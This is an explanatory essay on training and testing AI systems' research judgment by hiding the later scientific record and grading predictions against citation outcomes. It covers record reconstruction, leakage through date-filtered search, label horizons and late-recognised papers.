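# Training research judgment on historical cutoffs of the scientific record

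## Hiding the later record and grading predictions of what mattered

Research judgment, which many writers call research taste or scientific taste, is the ability to tell in advance which research questions, ideas or results will prove worth the effort. Doctoral students use it to choose thesis topics, and funding panels use it to choose among applications. One proposal is to use the history of science to teach it to AI systems, chiefly large language models (programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it). A trainer shows the system the scientific record up to a past date, asks which of that work would turn out to matter, and grades the answer by what happened next.

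Investors call this kind of exercise backtesting. FutureSearch, which develops forecasting methods with language models, gives the example of a rule that companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings are undervalued. To test the rule, an analyst lists every company that met the condition at each point in the past and calculates the return from buying it. A backtest of research judgment replaces shares with papers and ideas, and the return with some measure of later importance.

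### The procedure

The tester first picks an as-of date, the past date from which the judge must predict, such as 30 June 2017. The judge, human or machine, may see anything that existed by then and nothing later. This excludes later papers, textbooks and citation counts.

On 12 June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's large language models. Four days later seven of the eight posted *One Model To Learn Them All*, which described a single network that had learned translation, image captioning, speech recognition and several other tasks. For one question, the tester gives the judge both titles and abstracts and asks which paper other researchers will have cited more often by June 2022. The label horizon, the time between the as-of date and the date on which someone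 measures later importance, is five years here. Those years have already passed, so the tester can look up the answer in a minute. By 2022 tens of thousands of papers had cited *Attention Is All You Need*, and far fewer had cited *One Model To Learn Them All*.

Authorship and date barely distinguish these two papers, so the judge has to compare their ideas, and a careful reader in 2017 could have picked either one. The Transformer paper reported better English-to-German translation scores than any earlier system, but on a heavily studied task, while the other paper promised something broader. Larger question sets also use matched pairs. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs papers from the same field and year, because older papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations regardless of merit. A binary label marks the paper in each pair with significantly more citations.

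The evidence also has to be linked to later outcomes. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judgments of scientific ideas, does this by running the same collection software twice. A snapshot from the cutoff date, January 2025 for most of the models tested, provides the evidence a model can read, and a later snapshot provides the labels. Because both snapshots use the same formats and identifiers, the software can match a paper in the first to its outcome in the second.

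The judge can instead rank, say, fifty papers, estimate the probability that one of them will end up in the top tenth of its field, or write a list of new questions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that reads literature published up to the end of 2020 and writes research questions, which its developers then compare with the literature of 2021 to 2026. They count a question in the system's favour if researchers independently posed, answered or refuted it in those years, and they most value cases where later work overturned a published premise that the system had picked out. Writing open questions is closer to a scientist's daily work, but the questions are harder to grade because someone has to decide whether a later paper took up the system's question.

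### Scoring the answer

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the item that came out ahead. A judge who gets 34 of 50 pairs right scores 68%, while coin tosses would average 50%.

Unlike pairwise accuracy, the Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Suppose a judge gave the Transformer paper a 70% chance of winning its pair, and it won. The penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. On another pair, the same judge gives 90% to a paper that loses, for a penalty of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 0.45, whereas answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. The judge got one pair out of two right, the same accuracy expected from guessing, but has a worse Brier score because of the overconfident prediction on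 the second pair.

A judge trained to minimize its Brier score does best on average by stating an event's true chance, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its confidence. If the true chance is q and the judge states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

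The score used to test a model's predictions can also be used to train the model. Language models get their general knowledge in pretraining, when a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next word in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, which here would be as-of questions with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. That score can be a Brier score with its sign reversed. Several groups have trained models to judge research, and the one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) picked the better-performing of two competing AI research ideas 77% of the time.

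### Why people want it

Feedback on research arrives late. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that when a task's success shows only in the long run, as with business strategy, training on the results can take a lot of calendar time and data points are scarce. Developers instead use what a grader can judge immediately. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) observe in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that systems that generate research ideas usually learn from ratings of novelty, clarity and feasibility. An idea can have all three qualities and still lead to nothing. With a cutoff date in the past, the later results are already available, and there are millions of finished cases to train on.

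Experts could provide the labels instead, but they are expensive and they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, with four researchers per prompt. Before any discussion, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% after the researchers held a round of discussion in pairs and the team kept only judgments held with strong confidence. When the team also dropped proposal pairs whose scores differed by less than two points on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 77%, and 92 pairs remained. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched those labels 60% of the time, give or take roughly ten points because the set is so small. Historical labels are meant to show which proposals would have proved valuable, but even the filtered expert labels show only which ones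 experts prefer.

Automated AI research has made the need for research judgment more pressing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on one open problem in alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend). They did this because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Such agents make it easier to carry out research, but somebody still has to choose among the directions. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that making this choice and turning vague worries into precise questions are now the main bottleneck in alignment research, and expects humans to keep doing this work for at least another 18 months. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, argues that systems that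 predict discoveries and recommend questions help set science's agenda, which other machine-learning tools leave to people.

### Evans's case for historical data

Owain Evans made the clearest argument for using history to train models in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk given when 2024 models were current. The talk is about AI systems that help people form accurate beliefs, whether by forecasting, surveying a literature or proposing new ideas. Pretraining alone teaches a model to imitate text, with no particular preference for true statements or good hypotheses. Developers therefore need gold-standard examples of the behaviour they want, and Evans identifies three sources for them.

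Living people can rate the model's output, as they do when training chat assistants, if they can tell good work from bad. Algorithms can rate it where fixed rules decide the result. Evans's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose every game ended in a win or a loss that a computer could count. Evans also counts neural networks trained to imitate human raters as part of this group. The remaining source is historical data. The model predicts something that people later wrote, and developers can check the prediction against the record.

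The other two sources are of limited use for research judgment. There is no rulebook for deciding which paper is important, and the experts in the study by Baig and colleagues hardly agreed with each other. Historical labels also depend on human opinion, since a citation count is the sum of thousands of researchers' choices. But many of those researchers chose what to cite after seeing how the work held up, which a panel reading proposals cannot do.

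Evans suggests two uses for vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date. They are expensive, since Evans puts a state-of-the-art training run at upwards of $200 million. The first use is to measure how well a model with a 2019 cutoff forecasts events up to 2024. The second is to ask a model with a 1989 cutoff to reinvent ideas that have since proved good, such as the web, quantum computing, blockchains, transformers and behavioural economics. Quantum computing and behavioural economics are poor choices because the 1989 model's training text could already have covered them. David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a founding work of behavioural economics, in 1979.

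In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (2025) proposes a similar plan: train a model on text written before 1930 and see whether researchers working with it could recreate any of the major breakthroughs since. The researchers' prompts may not contain any term or idea that entered circulation after the cutoff. This rule is sensible because a question in modern vocabulary can give away part of its answer.

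*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, a post from early 2025, applies the proposal to alignment research. It responds to the "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry that developers who cannot solve alignment themselves will train AI systems to repeat their mistakes. The post proposes training agents on questions about which the graders have no strong preconceptions, then testing them by withholding alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it they discover. The historical record is used only for this test, and the training signal comes from elsewhere. One commenter objected that an agent would need severe restrictions on its knowledge before it lost the ability to tell original research from problems humans have already solved, and that such restrictions might severely impair its ability to do research.

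*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a smaller test in which models see only the headline finding of each of four safety papers from 2026 and propose the remaining experiments. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper but only two of seven from another. The answer key is what the authors did next, so the test measures skill at planning experiments but doesn't assess whether the project was worth starting.

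### Time slicing before language models

Hiding the later literature is an older practice. It comes from literature-based discovery, a branch of biomedical text mining that looks for connections nobody has noticed because the relevant findings are in separate papers. Preiss and Stevenson (2017) recount the founding case in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*. In 1986 Don Swanson saw that some papers linked Raynaud disease, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, to blood viscosity, while others linked blood viscosity to fish oil. He proposed a link between fish oil and the disease, and later work confirmed it.

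Developers of discovery programs at first tested them by feeding in the literature from before 1986 and checking whether they suggested fish oil. In *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008) pointed out that developers who knew the answer could tune a program until it appeared, and that finding one famous link did not show whether the program's hundreds or thousands of other suggestions were any good. Time slicing does not depend on a famous case. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt split MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, at 1 January 2004 and ran their program on the earlier part for Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia. They then checked whether the links it suggested appeared in papers from the next 21 months, counting only those absent from the earlier literature.

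Preiss and Stevenson did the same on a far larger scale, with a cutoff at the end of 2005 and an answer key of 1,193,495 pairs of concepts that first appeared together between 2006 and 2015. Their most precise setting produced about 131 million suggestions, of which about 213,000 were in the key. These matches made up 18% of the key and 0.16% of the suggestions.

Figures that low are partly an artefact of the method. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* calls time slicing the field's most objective evaluation method but finds two faults. Two terms can appear together in a later paper without any real link, and a suggestion may be right even if nobody has published it yet. Time slicing also rewards trivial connections as much as important ones. Delphi, a system described in Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021), targeted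 importance directly. It learned from almost 1.7 million biotechnology papers what distinguished those with the biggest impact after five years.

### Five premises

We need five premises to conclude from a model's success on past cases that it can help choose what to work on next. The model could get excellent backtest scores even if any one of them were false.

1. **The past record can be rebuilt.** Someone can assemble what a researcher could have read on 30 June 2017, free of anything that people added or revised afterwards.
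2. **Later importance can be labelled.** A measurable outcome, such as citations by 2022, lies close enough to what people mean by research that was worth the effort.
3. **The model does not know the outcome.** A present-day language model has met the Transformer throughout its training text and can pick the right paper from memory. The name for this is look-ahead leakage: information from after the as-of date reaches the model and helps it answer.
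4. **The questions resemble real choices.** Researchers in 2017 were choosing among half-formed ideas, most of which never became papers, and nobody had yet singled out the Transformer as something to ask about.
5. **The skill carries forward.** Whatever a model has learned from the winners and losers of 2017 still works on research whose outcome nobody knows, in fields that may since have changed their methods and their idea of a good problem.

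## Reconstructing the scientific record as it stood at a past date

To test a judge as of 30 June 2017, a tester needs a point-in-time record, which contains everything that was public on that day, with the wording and figures it had then. Items enter the record when they are published, even if the events they describe happened earlier. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) builds a record of this kind for 1 July 2026, mostly from news. One of its questions is whether British economic growth from April to June would exceed the previous quarter's. The quarter was over by 1 July, but the statistics office did not publish its first estimate until 13 August, so the record leaves it out. Similarly, an experiment that a laboratory finished in May 2017 and posted in September enters the record in September.

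Material from after the cutoff date may reveal the answer to the judge. If the record is missing material that was available at the time, the judge is less informed than scientists were then.

### Data vintages

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) within weeks, then revise it for years as better data arrive. A test of a forecasting rule on today's figures therefore uses numbers that forecasters did not have at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains a real-time data set of the successive releases, known as vintages, so that researchers can look up a quarter's growth as it was first reported.

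Company accounts also need to be kept as they stood at each date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures. A stock-picking rule tested on those databases would avoid Enron in 2000 because of figures that were not published until 2002.

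Language models mix up earlier and later versions of the same data. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, to recall quarterly US growth, once as first published and once as fully revised. They then calculated which weighted average of the two official series best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019. The best match was about 66% first release and 34% revised figure when they asked for first releases, and 59% revised figure and 41% first release when they asked for revised figures. Crane and colleagues point out that training text often lacks a clear date, so a model cannot always connect a growth figure with the right release. A perfect archive would not fix this, because the figures come from the model's own weights.

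### Papers, counts and labels

Papers also change after they are first posted. Most AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a public server for papers, whether or not they have been peer reviewed. The server keeps every version with its date. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains that this prevents an author's later additions from appearing under the original date. But the server returns the latest version by default, so a program that requests *Attention Is All You Need* by its June 2017 identifier gets the seventh version, from August 2023.

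Authors often revise their preprints. About 35% of the 1.2 million papers then on arXiv had more than one version, according to *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018). *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that authors had revised 39.5% of the computer science preprints that a journal or conference later published, compared with 27% of the rest. Many authors upload the accepted text, sometimes with the name of the conference across the top of the page. A judge who reads only the latest versions therefore sees more polished text for papers that reviewers went on to accept. Fetching the last version posted on or before the as-of date, which for a new paper is the first, easily avoids this problem.

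A single paper can also have several dates. The Transformer paper appeared on arXiv in June 2017 and at a conference that December, so a record for 30 June 2017 based on conference dates would omit it. The right date is the earliest on which the public could read the work, but databases don't always have it. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, gets much of its information from Crossref, where publishers register their articles, and *OpenAlex* (2025) notes that Crossref does not clean what publishers send. Even so, a manual check of 30 African publications in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex had the right year for all 30. The right year is enough for a five-year label horizon, but not for deciding what was public by the end of June.

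Dating a document too late is safer than dating it too early. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes an archive of 18.8 million news articles, warns that a date that is too early can expose later information. When an article's metadata has no date, the archive uses the time at which a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) fetched it, since the article must have existed by then.

Citation counts must be restored to their values at the past date, because today's count for a 2015 paper includes every citation it has received since. If a database lists each citing paper with its date, the old count can be recomputed by leaving out the later ones. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2 million papers published between 2005 and 2020. It started from one recent copy of Semantic Scholar, another large index, and cut the counts of the surrounding literature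 back to each paper's year of publication. Cutting by year may let in eleven months of later citations for a paper published in January.

A recount also inherits the index's errors. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) examined three journals for which Crossref held references that appear nowhere in the articles. These sneaked references made up at least 9% of 65,836 references and mainly benefited two authors. The citation platform in the study also missed at least 56% of the references that were in the articles. Missing yearly counts can also change the results. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (Papa, 2026) examined one researcher's 595 publications on Google Scholar, where a year without a figure may mean either no citations or no data. Treating the blanks as zeros raised the number of publications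 with a computable growth rate from 196 to 490 and replaced 14 of the top 50 in a ranking by citation acceleration.

Author profiles also change over time. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of an author's papers have at least h citations each, and it keeps rising for years after a career-making paper. A judge who sees a high 2026 h-index for someone who was a doctoral student in 2017 can tell that their work was later well cited. The programmer has to work out which papers belong to which author when several share a name, such as Wei Wang, and then recalculate each h-index from the papers and citations that existed at the cutoff date.

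Topic labels can also reveal later developments, which is easy to overlook. "Retrieval-augmented generation" was not a category in 2017, so a paper from that year has the label today because a field later formed around the idea. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 questions about the direction of AI research, avoids this by building its map of subfields only from papers published before the cutoff. Annotators checked a sample of the map's links and judged about 91% of them correct.

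A reconstructed record should include papers that were retracted after its cutoff date. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was part of the medical literature in 2000. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010, and the journal's website now shows the word "RETRACTED" before the title. A record for 2000 should contain the paper without that label. Citations to the paper should also be sorted by date, because an author who cited it in 2003 could not have known about the retraction. *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) separates citations to 72 retracted humanities publications into those from before and after the year of retraction, and puts citations from that year in neither group.

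Old papers can also go missing because a database has the wrong date. If a publisher scanned a 1935 article in 2005, a database may give it the later date, and a date filter would then drop it from a record for 1960. A tester can restore a paper's text much more easily than its obscurity, so the restored paper will be too easy to find. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas got little notice until 1900. It belongs in a record for 1890, but a judge who can search that record by keyword will find it in seconds.

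### Why a date filter is not enough

Limiting an ordinary search engine to results from before the as-of date would be far simpler but is unreliable, as Paleka and colleagues explain. Publishers update pages without changing the date on them. Old articles appear beside comments, advertisements and sidebars with current news, and the engine may not have the date a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result dated 14 January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

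The order of search results can also leak information, even when every page is old. Google ranks pages from 2019 with its present-day software, which reflects what people have cared about since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics. The top result had a wrong date. The next discussed the workings of the Electoral College, which few people looking up that date in 2019 would have wanted, since the attack on the US Capitol took place on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused these rankings, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018. But if the judge searches for "translation with neural networks" as of June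 2017 and the engine puts the Transformer paper first because it later became famous, the ranking reveals which paper turned out to matter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, searched for each with the cutoff set to the day the question opened, and had a language model check the roughly 100 pages returned per question. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions and at least one with the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. One page that passed the filter was a missile tracker first published in 2017, whose owners added launches until 2023. Another was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran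 that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which revealed that none had begun by 2024.

A forecasting model that received only pages with strong leaks had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.242 with clean pages. The gap overstates the usual effect of leaks, since El Lahib and colleagues used only questions for which they had found a page with the answer, and they removed the clean pages that would normally surround it. Their results for older cutoffs are more worrying for research judgment, because 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 cutoffs contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs. A backtest with a five-year label horizon needs an as-of date at least five years back, so its pages have had even longer to change.

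*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared search results saved while questions were still open with results from the same searches, repeated with date filters after the outcomes were known. The filtered results from one service, Exa, practically stated the outcome for 92% of the 60 questions tested. A model reading them had a Brier score of 0.080 (lower is better), compared with 0.224 when it read saved results from another service, Tavily. With filtered results from Google it scored 0.194, too close to 0.224 to count as a clear difference on so few questions. A strict date filter would also have discarded most of what a forecaster could have read at the time, because only 36.8% of the documents collected had any date.

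These questions are all about events in the news, and scientific papers change less than news pages. But a judge of research who can search the web will also find encyclopedia entries, blog posts and project pages, which do change.

Searching a collection of saved copies is safer. The best known is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. It holds only the versions its crawlers saved, and *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that links to unsaved pages produce errors and that the service limits how fast a program may use it. Wang and colleagues built their own collection from about 20 million news pages that a crawler had captured before the as-of date, plus the last revision of each relevant Wikipedia article before that date. Their search tool ranks documents by matching words and takes its word statistics only from the old documents, so a document's later fame can't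 affect its rank. Paleka and colleagues also suggest simple word matching but warn that it may find much less than a modern search engine.

Wang and colleagues added live web search to reach pages outside the archive. A language model screened each page without seeing the question and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they had 3,087 pages screened again with more careful reasoning, they found 14 leaks that the normal check had missed. Even that rate could matter when a single page can reveal the answer to a question.

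### PreScience, a worked case

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago, is the most thorough reconstruction of a scientific field so far. It is built around 97,820 AI papers posted on arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. Systems can learn from the first year's papers and must make predictions about the second year's. The benchmark also includes the work these papers build on most heavily, their authors' earlier papers, and the main sources of those earlier papers, for a total of 501,866 papers.

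Each author's publication count, citation count and h-index are those from the day the target paper appeared. When an AI agent searches the collection, a filter removes the target paper and everything from the same day or later. It also removes any paper that shares the target's title or 50 consecutive characters of its abstract, in case a copy of the target has an earlier date.

Ai2's February announcement, *PreScience* (2026), lists four tasks, but the current paper has seven. A reconstruction of the scientific record as it stood in March 2026 should contain the four-task version.

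| Task | What the system has to predict | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution generation | A paper's title and abstract, given its key references | 5.86 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones |
| Collaborator prediction | The co-authors of a paper's first author | nDCG 0.49 |
| Prior work selection | The key references of a team's next paper | nDCG 0.15 |
| Future combination prediction | Older papers that later work will draw on together with a given new paper | nDCG 0.38 |
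| Citation count prediction | Citations in the first 12 months | Average error of 4.31 citations |
| Topic trends | Change in each of 202 topics' share of papers | R² 0.17 |
| Topic-pair trends | The same for 4,334 pairs of topics | R² 0.19 |

The ranking score nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are near the top of the list. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome.

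These results are weak. The average paper received fewer than six citations in its first year, so an average error of 4.31 is large, and the errors were largest for highly cited papers, which matter most when choosing research. For predicting collaborators, simply counting past co-authorships scored 0.40, and the standard methods almost never identified collaborators who had not worked together before. On four of the tasks, programs that an AI coding agent had written and tested over 12 hours had or tied for the best score.

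A language model awarded the score of 5.86 for writing abstracts, and its rankings agree with experts' about as well as the experts agree with each other. A paraphrase of the real abstract gets 10, but an abstract copied at random from the paper's key references gets 4.31. The system is also given the few papers the new one builds on, typically two or three, whereas the researchers had to pick them from the whole literature. When GPT-5 received all of a paper's references, about 35 on average, its score rose from 5.62 to 6.89 on the same sample. The task therefore tests filling in a research plan more than choosing one.

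Ajith and colleagues also joined three of the tasks into a simulation of a year of AI research, starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024. For each simulated day, the program drew the number of new papers, assembled teams, chose references for them and had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts. It then added the new papers to the literature so that the next day's papers could build on them. The researchers ran the full year six times, at roughly 250 papers a day.

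The simulated papers were less diverse than real ones from the same months, and they became less novel as the year went on. Most of the decline disappeared when the team compared the papers only with literature from before the simulation began, so the papers were mainly repeating one another. The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than real ones, which suggests that the writing step caused the repetition. Some of the repetition arises because the program is designed to keep building on its own output. But a language model that suggested topics to a whole field and then read the resulting papers would be in much the same loop.

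The reconstruction has two weaknesses. GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, proposed most of the 202 topics and assigned all the labels. Ajith and colleagues asked it for topics active in the first year, then added others by hand to better cover the collection, which includes the year that systems must predict. The more serious weakness is that the team selected older papers by working backwards from the target papers. A 2015 paper is included only if a target paper builds on it, a target author wrote it, or an earlier paper by a target author built on it. Its inclusion in the record for October 2024 can therefore depend on a paper written in August 2025. Abandoned ideas from authors who have since left the field are probably missing. That should make it easier to guess which older work will prove useful, but the best system still scored only 0.15.

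### What no archive restores

A better crawl could recover papers missing from the archive, because they still exist, but much of what guides scientists is never written down. A laboratory that tries a method for six months and gives up seldom writes a paper about it. Suppose a 2014 paper proposed a method and nobody published a follow-up. A researcher in 2017 may have heard at a conference that three groups had tried it and failed. The archive contains only the original paper, so a judge who reads it can't tell whether the idea was neglected or had been tried and found not to work.

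Practical skill is also missing from the published record. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None had succeeded from written instructions alone, and every group with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one. Published papers are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular team can make a project work, which partly determines whether the project is worth starting.

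The surviving record depends on what librarians chose to keep, what publishers chose to scan, and what database companies chose to index, often after they knew which work had become important. Their choices also favour some countries over others. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex's reference lists for Chinese journal articles are often incomplete or wrong, so Chinese work that influenced other Chinese work can look as though nobody used it.

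Without records of failed work and informal discussions, a judge in a backtest has less information than scientists had at the time, so a low score may reflect missing information more than poor judgment. A collection that favours work that later mattered raises scores, because the presence of an obscure old paper suggests that somebody later found a use for it. Nobody can do much about either problem for 2017. A laboratory that wants a better record of 2026 can start now by saving its abandoned proposals, failed runs and internal discussions with their dates.

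## Deciding what counts as having proved important

The judge reads a restored version of the old record. To grade the judge's answers, the tester has to choose a measurable outcome, such as citations or a prize, and a date on which to measure it. Both choices affect which work counts as important, and a model trained on the results will learn to favour the same kind of work.

### When the count stops too early

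Suppose two papers in the same field come out on the same day.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, citations that year | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Paper B, citations that year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Paper A, total so far | 40 | 80 | 100 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| Paper B, total so far | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75 | 135 | 215 |

A tester who compares papers A and B after four years finds A ahead 110 to 75 and labels it more important. A year later, B leads 135 to 115, so the label goes to B.

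This is an effect of what statisticians call right-censoring, where observation ends before the outcome is complete. After four years the tester knows that B will end up with at least 75 citations, but not how many more it will get. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) give an idea of how common this is in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, which examined 14.7 million papers whose citations had started slowly before reaching a peak. When the data ended, 14% of these papers had not yet fallen to half their peak rate, and about 60% of that group had just had their most-cited year so far.

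Measuring every paper at the same age, say five years, makes old and new papers comparable, but five years may still be too short. *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) distinguishes papers that rise early and fade quickly from papers that rise late and fade slowly. It also notes that mathematics and the social sciences take much longer than biomedicine to recognise work, so a short window favours fields like biomedicine as well as papers that rise early.

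Recent papers have had less time than older ones to prove important. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. For papers, the measure of success could be reaching 100 citations. Suppose 100 papers were published six years ago and 100 three years ago. In each group, 10 papers succeed within three years, and 18 more of the older ones succeed by year six. Dividing all 38 successes by all 200 papers gives 19%, which is too low because half the papers have had only three years. Survival analysis calculates a separate rate for each period, using only papers that are old enough to have completed it and had not already succeeded. In the first three years, 20 of 200 papers succeed, so 90% do not. In the next three years, 18 of the 90 remaining older papers succeed, so 80% do not. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives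 0.72, so an estimated 28% of papers reach 100 citations within six years.

Dropping the unfinished cases would be simpler, but it would make success look faster than it is, because recent papers can have reached the mark only if they did so quickly. Of the 38 papers that have reached it, 20 (53%) did so within three years, compared with 10 of the 28 older papers among them (36%). A tester can avoid this bias by dropping all the recent papers, successful or not, but then the sample describes an older period of science.

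Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, found a partial way to use recent papers that don't yet have long-term citation counts. Their model predicts a paper's citations from its title, abstract and date, and it learns from counts taken each year for five years after publication. In a model built as of 2021, a paper from late 2019 contributes only its one-year count. The predictions were more accurate at longer horizons, which Li and Jacobson attribute to noise in the early counts. Accuracy fell for papers from 2020 to 2023, as computer science made up a growing share of arXiv papers and the older training papers became less representative.

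Survival analysis depends on a similar assumption, that recent papers will go on to behave as older ones did at the same age. It also can't provide estimates for years beyond the longest follow-up. Because its estimates describe groups, it can give the chance that a paper with B's early record will overtake one with A's, but not the missing label for this particular pair. It corrects only for the missing time, so if citations are a poor measure of importance, a well-estimated citation count will be too.

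### Work that others recognised late

A paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations is known as a sleeping beauty. Ke and colleagues measured how strongly 22 million papers fit this description. Their beauty coefficient draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the peak, it takes the gap between the line ℓ and the actual count c, divides by the count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and adds up the results:

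B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

For paper B above, taking year six as the peak, the line runs through 5, 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The gaps are 0, 10, 15, 10, 5 and 0, and the coefficient is about 2.1. Paper A peaks at once and scores 0. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption has the highest score in the collection, 11,600. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis. Citations of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics did so in 1994.

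Some of these papers were less neglected than their citation records suggest. Freundlich's adsorption equation was in chemistry textbooks for most of the twentieth century, and statisticians used Fisher's exact test, another high scorer, for decades before its citations surged. Scientists often use a standard method without citing its source, and citations also rise because far more papers are published now. Ke and colleagues warn against comparing coefficients across periods and fields.

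How rare late recognition is depends on the threshold used to define it. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports a 2003 finding that late recognition is exceptional and has little effect on citation statistics. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) notes that the top 0.1% of papers in Ke and colleagues' ranking showed a clear pattern of delay, ten times the share that earlier work had suggested. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the chance of waking from a deep sleep drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer. A trainer who draws pairs of papers at random will seldom draw a sleeping beauty. But a trainer who hopes to teach a model to spot neglected ideas needs these cases, and they count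 as failures under ordinary label horizons.

The recognition often comes from other fields. For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group went largely unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test case. A tester who counts only citations within one collection, as Li and Jacobson do with arXiv papers, will miss much of this recognition.

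Papers can also rise slowly without ever being ignored. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them into four groups by the shape of their citation curves. After two years, papers in the slowest group had received on average only 7% of their 50-year total, and their citation counts looked much like those of other papers. Yet a paper in that group had about a 60% chance of ending up among the most cited tenth of the sample. The sample includes only papers with at least 10 citations in their first five years, so it leaves out papers that were ignored at first.

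### Projecting the final count

If the early years follow a regular pattern, a tester could estimate the final count instead of waiting for it. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model in which well-cited papers attract further citations, every paper's novelty fades, and papers differ in how strongly their field responds to them. It predicts that after t years a paper will have

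c(t) = m(exp[λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1)

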